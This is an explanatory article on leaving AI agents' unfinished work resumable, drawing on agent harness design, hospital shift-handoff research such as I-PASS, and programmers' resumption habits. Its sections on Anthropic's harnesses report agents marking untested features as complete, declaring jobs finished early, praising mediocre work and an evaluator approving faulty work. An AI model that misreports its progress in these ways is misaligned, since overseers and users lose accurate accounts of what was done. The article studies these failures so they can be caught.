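# Leaving an AI agent's unfinished work in a state that a person or another agent can resume

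## What makes unfinished agent work resumable

Unfinished work is resumable when another person or agent can continue it without redoing finished steps, repeating actions that should happen only once, or contradicting decisions that still hold. Software teams have faced this problem for decades, whenever a colleague falls ill or changes jobs. It has become a practical problem for AI agents because they now spend hours or days on one task, and many runs end before the task is finished.

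An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. It requests an action, such as running a command or editing a file, observes the result, and chooses the next step. Anthropic's developer documentation gives an example in which an agent repairs the failing tests of one program file. The agent first runs the tests and sees three failures, then reads two files. On its third turn it edits the code and reruns the tests, which now pass, and it reports the fix in a final message. The full sequence of messages, actions and observations is the agent's trajectory. With a cap of two turns, the run would have ended just before the edit. The files on disk would be unchanged, and only the trajectory would contain what the agent had learned about which tests fail and what the relevant code looks like.

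A model relies on the software around it, known as the harness, to run its tools, store its files and start its sessions. At each step the harness also sends the model the history so far, which has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives the size as one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for the company's newer models and 200,000 for the others. Instructions, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own output all count towards it. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, and the decline starts well before the window is full.

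The usual remedy is compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* defines as replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the summary in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, keeps architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The summary may omit details that matter later, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

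A context reset goes further, because the harness clears the context window and starts a new agent with a structured handoff from the old one. Anthropic relied on resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to wrap up its work early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so the engineer in charge stopped using resets. The right method seems to depend on the model, but with either method, a written account has to replace the history.

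### Why runs stop midway

A full context window is the most predictable reason an agent stops before finishing. If the history alone is too long, Anthropic's interface rejects the request. If the model reaches the limit while writing, its output is cut off there. Harnesses that compact the history before the window fills avoid the halt, but the agent then retains less detail about its earlier work.

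A crash can stop an agent before it has prepared its work for a handoff. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service that kept the harness, the workspace and the session log (a running record of everything that happened) in one container, an isolated environment on a server. When the container failed, the session was lost. The engineers then moved the log outside the container, so that a new harness can read it after a crash and resume from the last event. The log can also hold far more than the context window, because compaction removes messages from the window but not from the log.

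Many operators also cap the number of turns or the money a run may spend. Some caps make restarting harder than others. In Docker's agent software, reaching the budget ends the run with no prompt to continue, and somebody has to edit the configuration to raise the limit. A cap can also interrupt work at any point. In Claude Code, the response that crosses the spending limit still completes, but the harness stops any helper agents running in the background, however far they have got.

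Users also interrupt agents to look at partial results, correct an error they have spotted, or revise the goal, according to *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), which introduces a test of how web-browsing agents cope with interruptions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarises a February 2026 study in which Anthropic counted interruptions in Claude Code. New users interrupted about 5 percent of work steps and experienced users about 9 percent. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Some interruptions transferred the work to the user, who either had received enough help to go on alone (7 percent) or wanted to take the next step themselves (another 7 percent).

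Agents also stop on their own. In the same study, 11 percent of Claude's pauses were requests for approval. The wait for approval can be long, and Osmani (2026) points out in *Long-running Agents* that in most set-ups the saved state goes out of date during the wait, so the agent resumes in a slightly different environment from the one it left.

The last cause is a change of model. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) describes users who start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when it struggles, or who start with a strong model and switch to a cheaper one once the hard reasoning looks complete. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) studies how to automate the switch to a stronger model, which is hard to time because switching immediately wastes the cheap model's price advantage and switching late may leave little to rescue. Models can also change for safety reasons. Anthropic's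 *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when a safety classifier flags certain requests, a less capable model takes over for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Material in a file or web page can trigger this even if the user typed nothing unusual.

### What a successor needs

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new format while the service stays online. The agent edits the application's code so that it can read both the old table and the new one. It tries to copy every record in a single operation, but this locks customers out of their accounts, so it switches to small batches. It asks the head of data for permission to delete the old table at the end and keeps copying while it waits. The run stops with 60 percent of the records copied and no answer yet.

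The handoff point is the moment an agent stops with its work unfinished. The agent that worked up to that point is the predecessor, and the person or agent that continues is the successor. A handoff note is a text in which the predecessor tells the successor what it did, what it found, what remains and why. Without a note, the successor still needs those four things, and the files will supply most of the first, what the predecessor did.

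A person or agent taking over the work needs to know the state of both the files and the outside world. Suppose an agent stops after editing some code and copying 60 percent of a set of customer records to a database server. Its successor can read the edited code on disk, but must query the server to find out how many records were copied. Copying the records was an outside effect, a change beyond the agent's own files and memory, so restoring the code from a checkpoint (a saved copy of some part of the state, from which execution can restart) doesn't undo it. If a script then starts again from the first customer, it may enter the copied records twice.

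A successor needs the evidence the predecessor gathered, including its failed attempts. Nothing in the code records the single large copy, because the agent removed that code when it gave up on the approach. To a newcomer the batches look slow, and the obvious improvement is a single large copy, which is what locked customers out. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, make the same point about software repairs: from the files alone, a successor cannot tell what the predecessor tested, what failed, or why a file changed. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points across 75 tasks. At 110 of those points the repair was still unfinished, at 61 the code already passed the official tests, and at 10 the agent had broken something that used to work. A successor that opens the folder finds no label showing whether it needs to finish the repair or leave a good one alone.

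To resume unfinished work, a person or agent needs to know the intent behind half-made changes. For example, code that reads both the old and new tables during a data migration may be a temporary bridge, to be removed once the last record has moved, but a reader could mistake it for careless duplication or a permanent design. Running finished code helps show what it is for, but a half-made change doesn't yet do what it was meant to do, so the reader has to guess.

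A successor also needs to know which restrictions and decisions are still in force. The missing permission is a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it. Moving the remaining 40 percent of records is an open obligation, something the original request still requires. A successor that finds two customer tables and an instruction to adopt the new format might delete the old table to finish the job, and lose every customer record that exists nowhere else. Anthropic recommends keeping standing rules in a file that the harness reloads with each request, but this condition arose during the run, so it will be in that file only if somebody added it.

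A capable successor can recover part of what is missing by rerunning tests, querying the server and making a fair guess at what the bridge is for. KC and Budathoki call this extra effort "handoff debt". In their main experiment, successors with some record of the earlier run took 20 to 59 percent fewer steps, at the median, than successors with only the files. How far effort helps differs among the four parts. A successor can recover evidence by repeating the work, but repeating the single large copy would lock customers out a second time. It can recover intent by guessing well. It can't find the request for permission by reading code, because the request is in the head of data's inbox.

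### Three possible successors

The successor most like the original agent is the same model with an empty context. Anthropic, quoted by VentureBeat, writes that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Osmani relates that the company has also compared this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive knowing nothing of the previous shift. The new session knows only what was written down about the earlier work. It shares its predecessor's habits, which helps it read the notes and code but can also lead it to repeat mistakes. If the predecessor made the mistake of copying all the records at once, the successor will probably think of doing the same.

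A different model may be at a disadvantage even if it receives the whole trajectory. Ganz and colleagues write that the history can contain reasoning the new model would not have produced and mistakes it would not have made. In their coding tests, stronger models that took over from weaker ones solved more tasks when they got the edited files without the history, but weaker models that took over from stronger ones did worse without the history.

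The agent that resumes the work may not receive its full history. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what happens when a safety classifier stops a model partway through a response and another model takes over. If the application was streaming the response, the second model receives the text written so far, but not the accompanying reasoning and tool calls. If it wasn't streaming, the second model receives none of the partial output. During a migration, a missing tool call could be the one that copied the last batch.

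The third possibility is that a person resumes the work. In principle a person can also read the full log, but a million tokens is as long as several long novels, and Osmani counts the time it takes to audit a day of autonomous work among the unsolved problems of long-running agents. Compaction adds to the difficulty. A developer at slhck.info (2026) describes coming back to a session and being unable to see easily what the summary had kept, what it had discarded and which assumptions had survived. On the other hand, a person may know things that aren't in any file, such as who the head of data is and whether she is on holiday. A person may also have the authority, which neither model has, to grant the permission.

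### The argument from oversight

Resumable work saves time and money, which is reason enough for many teams to want it. It arguably also makes agents easier to control, because people can stop them with less disruption. Suppose an operator watching the migration sees the agent open a table of payment details that it has no evident need for. If stopping the run would throw away a day's work and leave the database in a condition nobody understands, the operator has a reason to let the agent continue. If a successor can pick up the work in a few minutes, the operator can stop the agent on suspicion alone, investigate, and let the work resume if nothing is wrong. The operator can also give the rest of the job to another model.

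This is an argument rather than a finding. The takeover experiments of KC and Budathoki measure how much effort a successor spends, not whether people intervene sooner when that effort is small. The figures in The Decoder are at best suggestive. Experienced users of Claude Code let more sessions run without approving each action, and they interrupt somewhat more often. Anthropic reads this as a shift from checking every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That kind of oversight depends on interruption, so the effort of taking over ought to matter, but the study did not vary it.

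Being able to stop an agent and resume its work later may help little if the harder part is noticing that something is wrong. Operators who know they can always stop an agent may also watch it less closely or give it more freedom. Frequent stops are a problem even when work resumes smoothly, because, as Anthropic observes, an agent that halts at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. A stop that is easy for the successor to resume from can still leave outside systems in a bad state. For example, an agent that halts after copying a batch of records but before marking the batch as copied leaves a worse mess than one that ran for thirty seconds longer.

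## What hospital shift-change research found

Hospital doctors hand over unfinished work at the end of every shift, and a colleague who may never have met the patients becomes responsible for them. Limits on junior doctors' working hours have made these handoffs more frequent. Over the past two decades, researchers have recorded what doctors leave out, tried a standard format in dozens of hospitals, and counted medical errors before and after hospitals introduced it.

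### What gets lost between shifts

For *Communication failures in patient sign-out and suggestions for improvement* (2005), Arora, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 26 interns (first-year doctors) who had just taken over a total of 82 patients. The interns traced 25 incidents to a poor handoff. Typical omissions were medications, active problems and tests whose results had not come back, which resemble the unanswered request to the head of data in the database migration. Other incidents happened because of how the handoff was done, for example without a face-to-face conversation. Nearly all the incidents left the receiving doctor unsure what to do, which can lead to repeated tests, a hospital version of handoff debt. The interviews can't show how common omissions are, because the researchers asked specifically about things that had gone wrong.

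Senders often don't notice what they have failed to convey. In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) questioned interns on both sides of handoffs at the University of Chicago. For each of 72 patients, the outgoing intern predicted what the incoming intern would name as the important information, and the reasons behind it. The incoming intern then named what had come across as important. The most important piece of information failed to get across 60 percent of the time, although the outgoing intern believed it had. The two interns also disagreed about the reasons for 60 percent of the items, but they rated the quality of their handoffs highly.

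UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010) describes good conditions for the hand-offs. The interns talked for 10 to 15 minutes in a dedicated room, with more experienced doctors supervising. Some of the 60 percent may reflect disagreement about priorities, since a receiving doctor can take in a fact without ranking it among the most important. Such disagreement would still matter to a patient if the night doctor considered their main risk minor.

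Chang and colleagues explain the result with a theory from the psychology of communication, which holds that speakers think egocentrically and overestimate how much a listener understands. For example, an outgoing doctor might say "keep an eye on her breathing". That seems complete to the doctor, who remembers the whole afternoon, including the drug that caused the trouble, but the listener has only the sentence. To judge its clarity, the doctor would have to set aside everything the listener doesn't know, which people do badly.

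To-do items got across 65 percent of the time and advice about what might happen next 69 percent, but plain facts only 38 percent. Instructions probably do better because they include what to do with the information, whereas the listener has to work out why a plain fact matters. By that reasoning, "do not delete the old table until the head of data agrees" is safer to write than "the old table still exists".

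More experienced doctors don't seem to hand off patients any better. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, studied 30 doctors in Geneva who each handed six patients to a colleague during a simulated Friday night. Three senior doctors had agreed on the essential content for each case, though three others might have chosen differently. On average, the handoffs contained 52 percent of that content, and 37 percent of what the doctors said was on the experts' list. Supervisors, who had on average 6.5 more years of practice, did no better than residents. More than half of the handoffs contained no warning about what might go wrong, though the experts hadn't listed one for three of the eight cases either.

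### The five elements of I-PASS

A group of paediatricians developed I-PASS, a format for spoken and written handoffs. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. *Tool: I-PASS*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), lists what belongs under each heading. I-PASS replaced a longer mnemonic, SIGNOUT, which residents in an earlier study had complained they couldn't remember. Amy Starmer, the Boston paediatrician who led the project, said in an interview that she had trouble with it too (AHRQ PSNet, *In Conversation With… Amy J. Starmer, MD, MPH*, 2016).

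For illness severity, the sender classifies the patient as stable, unstable or a "watcher". Williams, Chien and Ribeira, emergency doctors at Stanford, define a watcher as a patient who any clinician feels may be at risk of deterioration. The half-finished migration would be a watcher, because nothing is broken yet but one careless deletion could do great damage. A successor that takes over several jobs would know from this label to be careful with the migration.

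The patient summary covers the events that led to admission, the treatment so far, the current assessment and the plan. It made up about 73 percent of what the Geneva doctors said. For the migration, it would cover the purpose of the new format, the temporary code that reads both tables, the failed attempt to copy everything at once and the progress of the batches.

Each entry on the action list has a deadline and an owner. The successor would be responsible for finishing the remaining 40 percent of the copying and then removing the code that reads the old table. The head of data would decide whether to delete that table. Without the owner's name, "delete the old table" looks like another job for the successor.

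Situation awareness and contingency planning covers what might happen and what to do if it does, preferably as if/then statements. For example, an agent handing off a migration could write, "If customers report that they can't log in, stop the copying and use smaller batches," and "If the head of data refuses permission, keep both tables and tell the person who ordered the migration."

In the last element, synthesis or read-back, the receiver summarises the handoff aloud, restates the main tasks and asks questions. If the agent taking over the migration replies that it will copy the remaining records and then delete the old table, its predecessor can correct it before anything is lost. Read-back addresses the problem that Chang and colleagues identified, because the sender no longer has to guess what the receiver understood. Starmer told AHRQ PSNet that doctors resisted this step at first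 but came to value it highly, because it often prompted questions that nobody would otherwise have asked. Few doctors do it unprompted. In the Geneva simulation, all 30 doctors asked questions about the handoff they received, but only one summarised any of it back, for one patient.

### The nine-hospital trial

Starmer, Spector and colleagues reported the main test of the method in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014). Nine children's units in the United States and Canada recorded errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then recorded errors again in the same months a year later. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, in which an error harmed the patient, fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handoffs included more of the key information and took about as long as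 before (2.4 minutes per patient before and 2.5 after). Six of the nine sites had significantly fewer errors.

A before-and-after design has no comparison group, so anything else that changed in those hospitals over the same period could have contributed to the fall. As a partial check, adverse events that no one could have prevented, which a better handoff shouldn't affect, barely changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100 admissions). The two doctors who classified each incident did not know which period it came from, but the nurses who gathered the reports did. Results also varied by site. Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but at three errors did not fall significantly, and at one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, a rise that could be due to chance.

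The trial provides even less evidence about the mnemonic itself, because the hospitals introduced it as part of a larger programme. Doctors attended a two-hour workshop and an hour of role-play, and completed a computer module. Senior staff watched real handoffs and gave feedback, and the hospitals kept promoting the programme with a logo and posters. To measure the mnemonic's own effect, researchers would have had to give some hospitals the same training and supervision without it. Robert Wachter, who interviewed Starmer for AHRQ PSNet, suggested that the fall in errors looked too large for better handoffs alone to explain. She replied that he could be right, since the programme also taught teamwork and communication in general. She also said that emailing the five letters to staff would not produce the same result. A developer who copies the I-PASS headings into an agent's instructions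 is therefore using only one part of the programme that the trial tested.

### Later and less favourable results

A later, larger study, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023), covered 32 hospitals and added adult wards and community hospitals. The share of spoken handoffs with all five elements rose from 20 to 66 percent, and the share in which the receiver gave a good synthesis rose from 31 to 83 percent. Harm that residents attributed to poor handoffs fell by 47 percent.

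That figure is weaker evidence than the smaller one from 2014. The researchers asked residents how many of their patients had been harmed by a bad handoff, and did not review medical records. Only 59 percent of the surveys came back, and the residents knew that their hospital had just adopted a programme to improve handoffs. Several of the researchers also own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed and left the analysis to statisticians with no role in the programme.

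Independent teams have had less success. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an AHRQ review of studies published up to mid-2024, says that almost all the evidence of better patient outcomes comes from the developers of I-PASS. Neither of the two randomised trials it found showed a significant effect on patients. The reviewers suggest that measures such as length of stay may be too insensitive to detect a benefit. That can't be the whole explanation, because a trial in six Argentine children's intensive care units counted preventable adverse events and found 60.4 per 1,000 days in hospital both with and without I-PASS, although doctors followed the format much more closely after training. The margin of error was wide, from a 26 percent fall to a 34 percent rise, and intensive care staff may already be so careful that a better handoff adds little.

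AHRQ still rates the evidence for I-PASS as moderate. It gives a low rating to the evidence for SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation), the only other format with more than one study. The reviewers raised the I-PASS rating from low partly because there are good theoretical reasons to expect structured handoffs to work and because similar practices have helped in aviation. That seems fair, but it means the rating is based on plausibility as well as on results from patients.

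In a study of bone and joint surgery, handoffs improved without any visible benefit to patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, added an adapted I-PASS template to the electronic records of two hospitals. They checked 705 handoffs, and eight of nine quality measures were still better after 18 months. But readmissions, infections, blood clots and delirium were no less common among about 1,000 patients from after the change than among about 1,000 from before it.

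The sample may have been too small to reveal a difference, and the hospitals introduced the template by email, without the workshops and role-play of the 2014 trial. Stenquist and colleagues also point out that their method could measure whether each element was present but not whether it was accurate. A doctor could fill in every heading with out-of-date information and still get full marks. The severity label was also hard to apply. Doctors called only 1.6 percent of patients "watchers", which the researchers think is too few, and no field of medicine has agreed on a formal definition of the term.

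Doctors may also stop using a handoff format that takes too much work. Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, describe a pilot in Atlanta in which doctors used the written I-PASS tool 45 percent of the time and abandoned it when the project ended. They resented writing a full entry for every stable patient, and some suspected that the night staff never read the entries. Most preferred the chat function in the hospital's records system, and several valued it because the receiver could reply. They proposed keeping written handoffs for watchers (patients who might get worse), for patients who needed follow-up, and for cases where the day doctor had advice about what might happen overnight.

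Researchers have studied whether changing the anaesthetist during surgery harms patients. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, combined 13 retrospective studies with one randomised trial. Patients whose anaesthetist handed over during surgery had a 44 percent higher relative risk of death or serious complications in hospital. But longer operations are more likely both to run past the end of a shift and to go badly. In a 2019 study, *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, the link disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the length and timing of the operation and the patient's other illnesses.

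Meersch and colleagues avoided that problem in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (2022) by assigning patients at random. In 12 German centres, 1,817 patients had either one anaesthetist throughout or a complete change of anaesthetist partway. Within 30 days, 30 percent of the handover group and 33 percent of the others had died, returned to hospital or suffered a serious complication, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the centres used a standard handover protocol, so the trial gives no information about formats, but it suggests that a handover without a standard protocol need not be dangerous. This is possibly because an anaesthetist who takes over can see the patient and the monitors, and so depends less on what the colleague remembers to mention. A successor agent that can inspect the code and the server has part of the same advantage.

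### What carries over to agents

The findings about content probably carry over best. The items that doctors often omit or fail to get across, such as pending tasks, contingency plans and the reasons for decisions, are a reasonable starting point for agents' structured notes. The egocentric error may carry over as well. An agent writing a note at the end of a long run has the whole run in its context window, so it can fail to notice that a sentence depends on that history, as a doctor can at the end of a shift. But Chang and colleagues studied people, and language models may misjudge their readers more or less than people do.

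Much of the effort behind I-PASS went into persuading busy doctors to use it. Getting agents to comply is much easier, because a harness can keep a session open until every heading has some text under it. This solves the problem Kapuria and colleagues describe but makes the one Stenquist and colleagues describe more pressing, since a compulsory heading can hold vague or false text. A 2026 review of emergency care, *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, makes a similar point about SBAR, whose effect depends partly on whether doctors use it to communicate uncertainty that a colleague can act on or merely to complete a form. Doctors keep handoffs short because two people have to stop work for them. An agent can easily write a long note, but its successor has to fit that note into its context window.

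Read-back is the hardest part to transfer, because a stopped agent usually cannot answer questions. The successor can still restate the note in its own words, which may expose gaps or contradictions, but no one who knows what the note was meant to say is there to correct it. In a planned stop, the harness could start the successor while the predecessor still has its full history, and send the successor's summary to the predecessor to check. A user could also review the summary, and would probably notice a mistaken goal more readily than a mistaken detail. Without either check, the successor has to compare the note with the files and the outside systems, which can't reveal a condition that the predecessor never wrote down.

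## Keeping the working files ready for a successor

Programmers often return to half-finished work, usually their own. In *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber analysed about 10,000 sessions from 85 programmers, using activity logged by their editing software in 2005. They counted a new session after any break of 15 minutes or more, and measured how long each programmer then took to make a first edit to the code.

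Programmers made their first change within a minute in only 10 percent of the sessions that involved editing, and took more than half an hour in about 30 percent. Data from 12 developers at one company also showed where they looked. They typically visited several places in the code before their first edit, seven on average. In only 17 percent of sessions, they went back to the function they had last changed. When they did, they started editing within a minute 35 percent of the time, so the last edit is a good starting point in those few sessions.

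Few of the programmers consulted written records. They opened the revision history before editing in 4 percent of sessions and a task list in 9 percent. In a separate dataset from November 2008, about 11,200 programmers viewed a task list and 22 recorded a subtask. The delays are upper limits on the time lost to interruption, because some programmers were starting a new task rather than resuming an old one. The software also couldn't detect notes on paper or comments in the code.

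*Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks* (DeLine and Parnin, 2010) surveyed 371 programmers and found that they rely heavily on such notes. In a laboratory experiment, programmers who also had an automatic record of their recent activity completed interrupted tasks at twice the rate of those with only their own notes. They preferred a record that showed snippets of code in the order they had worked on them. These cues may work partly by reminding programmers of what they were doing. A new agent session has no memory of the earlier work, so it probably needs more explanation alongside the record.

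### Habits that software teams already have

Most teams keep their code in a repository, which stores files with their full history. Many manage it with a program called Git. A commit is a saved set of changes with a short message. A good message gives the reason for the change, which the code often can't show. An example is "Copy records in small batches because one large copy locked customers out". A branch is a separate line of commits. Programmers often put unfinished changes on a work-in-progress branch so colleagues who build on the main branch don't receive them by accident.

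Sutton (2019) argues that every commit should pass all the tests, so that the work is always potentially ready to merge and the programmer can decide later how many commits to submit for review together. A successor can also start safely from any commit. A programmer at the consultancy Industrial Logic describes hours spent looking for a fault in new code before learning that a colleague had put a broken commit on the shared branch. Testing the code before changing anything would have revealed the fault at once.

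Some programmers leave a test failing on purpose. Kent Beck, in a book on test-driven development, advises doing this at the end of the day, so that the next morning's test run shows where to begin. According to a commenter in use Perl's *Failed tests as a shortcut to the zone* (2003), Beck got the idea from Richard Gabriel, who had adapted it from advice to writers to stop just before the tension resolves. Ayende, in *Leave a failing test*, reports mixed success and says the trick works only if the programmer writes the test, sees it fail and leaves immediately.

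Another commenter on use Perl disliked leaving work undone overnight and compromised by committing everything except the failing test, which stayed on their own machine. This suits a person who returns to the same desk, but a successor on another machine would never receive the test. An agent would do better to put the test on a labelled work-in-progress branch.

Parnin's *Programmer Interrupted* describes programmers who leave a crude reminder, a deliberate error that stops the program from compiling. Nobody can overlook the error, but it also blocks other tasks in the same code. A "TODO" comment doesn't block other work, but nothing prompts anyone to read it. A failing test avoids both problems if the successor runs the tests.

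A handoff needs explicit agreement on who is in charge, which files alone can't provide. Google's *Managing Incidents* describes how the company's engineers handle this during outages. One person, the incident commander, keeps a live document on the state of the incident. The document may be messy as long as people can use it. In the worked example, the team records that going back to an earlier release didn't help. At the end of the day, the commander briefs a replacement by phone or video, says "You're now the incident commander, okay?", and stays on the line until the replacement firmly agrees. The team also tells everyone else who has taken over.

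The question resembles the read-back in I-PASS, but its purpose is to transfer responsibility rather than to check understanding. Agents need a similar transfer whenever the predecessor might still be running. A harness that loses contact with a session may start another as if the first had crashed, when the first is still copying customer records. To prevent this, the harness can let only one session at a time make changes, and withdraw that right from the old session before the new one begins.

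### Anthropic's design of November 2025

Anthropic's engineers turned several of these habits into instructions for agents. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (26 November 2025) begins with an experiment in which they ran Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop across many context windows and asked it to build a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website. Even with compaction available, the agent did not produce a web application fit for real users.

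The agent often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half-built and undocumented. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later in the project, the agent would start a new session, see working features and declare the job finished. It also marked features as complete without testing them properly, and lost time working out how to start the application.

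The engineers responded by giving the first session a different prompt from the others. They call the first session the "initializer agent" and the later ones "coding agents", although the tools and the rest of the harness are the same. To prepare the project, the initializer agent writes a setup script, a progress file and a feature list, and makes an initial commit that shows which files it added.

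The feature list is meant to keep an agent from declaring the work finished too early. It expands the user's short request into specific requirements, more than 200 in the case of the chat website. One entry requires that the "New Chat" button create a fresh conversation. The entry lists five steps for checking this, from opening the main page to confirming that the conversation appears in the sidebar, and has a "passes" field set to "false". Every feature starts as false, so an agent that finds 60 entries still marked false can clearly see that the job isn't done.

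The list is in JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs can read easily. Anthropic chose it because the model was less likely to overwrite or wrongly change a JSON file than one in Markdown, a format for ordinary text. The prompt allows later sessions to change only the "passes" field and warns them that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. In their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, Anthropic employees Prabaker and Wilson (2026) add that the format does not prevent destructive edits. A harness could reject any change outside the "passes" field, which would be safer than relying on the prompt.

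Each later session then follows the same routine:

1. Confirm the working directory, and read the progress file, the feature list and the recent commits.
2. Run the setup script to start the application, and check that its basic functions work. For the chat website, the agent opens a new chat, sends a message and waits for a reply.
3. Repair anything that is broken, then choose one important feature that doesn't pass yet.
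4. Build that feature and test it in a browser, as a user would.
5. If it works, change "passes" to "true", commit the code with a descriptive message and add a summary to the progress file.

Working on one feature at a time, which Anthropic describes as critical, stops the agent from attempting everything at once. The next session can read what happened in the progress file and commit history instead of guessing, and the commits also let an agent undo a bad change and return to working code. With the setup script, the next session doesn't have to work out how to start the application. The agent checks the application at the start because building a new feature on a broken application will probably make the fault worse.

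Browser testing keeps Claude from marking features as done without testing them properly. Unless explicitly told to test in a browser, Claude would run small tests of the code or send requests to the server, and miss that the feature didn't work for a user. With a browser, it found faults that were not obvious from the code. But it couldn't see the browser's own pop-up alerts, and features that depended on them tended to have more bugs.

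An agent should end each session with the code in a "clean state", which Anthropic defines as fit to merge into the main branch. The code should have no major bugs, and be orderly and well documented enough that a developer can start a new feature without first cleaning up an unrelated mess.

The design is a sensible response to the failures the engineers saw, but the published evidence for it is thin. Anthropic reports a dramatic improvement from the browser tools but gives no success rates from before and after, and it reports no runs that leave out one part of the design at a time. It also developed the routine for web applications, where an agent can open the product and try it. The company expects some of the lessons to apply to scientific research and financial modelling, where it may be harder to devise a quick test of whether everything still works.

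### What changed in 2026

*Harness design for long-running application development*, Anthropic's March 2026 follow-up, divides the work among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application and reports faults. Under the 2025 design, the session that built a feature also decided whether it passed. The new design uses a separate evaluator because agents tend to praise their own work, even when it is plainly mediocre.

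The planner describes the product without settling technical details, because a mistake at that stage would spread through everything built on it. Prabaker and Wilson mention this weakness in the earlier design, where a list of hundreds of features could force later sessions to carry out mistaken decisions. In the new harness, the generator and evaluator settle the details just before each stage of work, or "sprint", by exchanging files until they agree on what to build and how to test it. For one sprint, on the level editor of a video game maker, they agreed on 27 criteria.

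Anthropic gave the request for the game maker both to this harness and to a single agent, each using Opus 4.5. The single agent's game looked plausible, but its characters didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a game that a person could play, though some of the physics was rough and one wall was too high to jump. According to yx-yan's *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. Each ran only once, and the harness had a far more ambitious plan, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

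The evaluator also needed several rounds of adjustment. In early runs it found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. In each round, the engineer read its logs, looked for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions.

Newer models made parts of this setup unnecessary. Context resets were already unnecessary with Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the sprints and had the evaluator test the application after the build instead of after each sprint. The generator worked coherently on a music production program for more than two hours without anyone dividing the job into features. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124.

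The agent still overstated what it had finished. In the music program, the evaluator found a record button that switched on and off without capturing sound, and clips that a user couldn't drag along the timeline. Attempting too much at once seems to have been a weakness of particular models, whereas treating unfinished features as finished continued at least through Opus 4.6. Anthropic kept the planner too, because without it the generator built less ambitious applications. It considers the evaluator worth its cost only for tasks the model can't do reliably alone, and stronger models have since become able to do more tasks without it.

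These experiments measured the quality of finished applications and didn't test whether a successor could resume after an unplanned stop. A model that can work for two hours without a reset can still crash or reach a spending limit after 90 minutes. Prabaker and Wilson also point out that continuous sessions depend on compaction, whose summaries can drift from the original. The simplified harness therefore kept its shared files on disk.

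### How often to tidy up

A convenient unit of work is the smallest change that an agent can test and describe separately. Osmani recommends committing after every "meaningful unit of work" and warns against saving progress at every step or only at the end. Parnin and Rugaber cite an experiment suggesting that interruptions disrupt people less after they complete a subtask, because they have less to remember. These units can be small. The PyPI page for *autonomous coding*, a package that follows Anthropic's two-agent pattern, gives 5 to 15 minutes for each coding session. At one feature per session, 200 features would take roughly 17 to 50 hours.

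Tidying takes time that the agent could spend on the task, and much of that time is wasted if no interruption comes. Suppose a task needs five hours of work, and testing, committing and updating the log takes three minutes. Doing this every 15 minutes takes an hour in total, while doing it hourly takes 15 minutes. A stop at a random moment loses half an interval of work on average, which is 7.5 minutes with the frequent routine and 30 with the hourly one. With one stop, the hourly routine takes less time overall (45 minutes of tidying and lost work against 67.5), but with four stops the frequent routine does (90 minutes against 135). These totals assume that the successor must redo everything since the last commit, which overstates the loss if the edited files survive. They also leave out the harm done if the successor repeats an action with outside effects.

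The overhead of reading logs and tidying up grows with the number of sessions. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. If each session had spent a tenth of its budget on this overhead, it would have cost about $2,000 in total.

kexizeroing's *Harness engineering guide* summarises how developers who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merge small changes quickly and often rerun an unreliable test rather than hold up the work. They reason that agents produce far more than people can review, so "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". This is persuasive for code that another agent can repair in minutes, but much less so for a customer database, where people may lose access to their accounts before a mistake is corrected.

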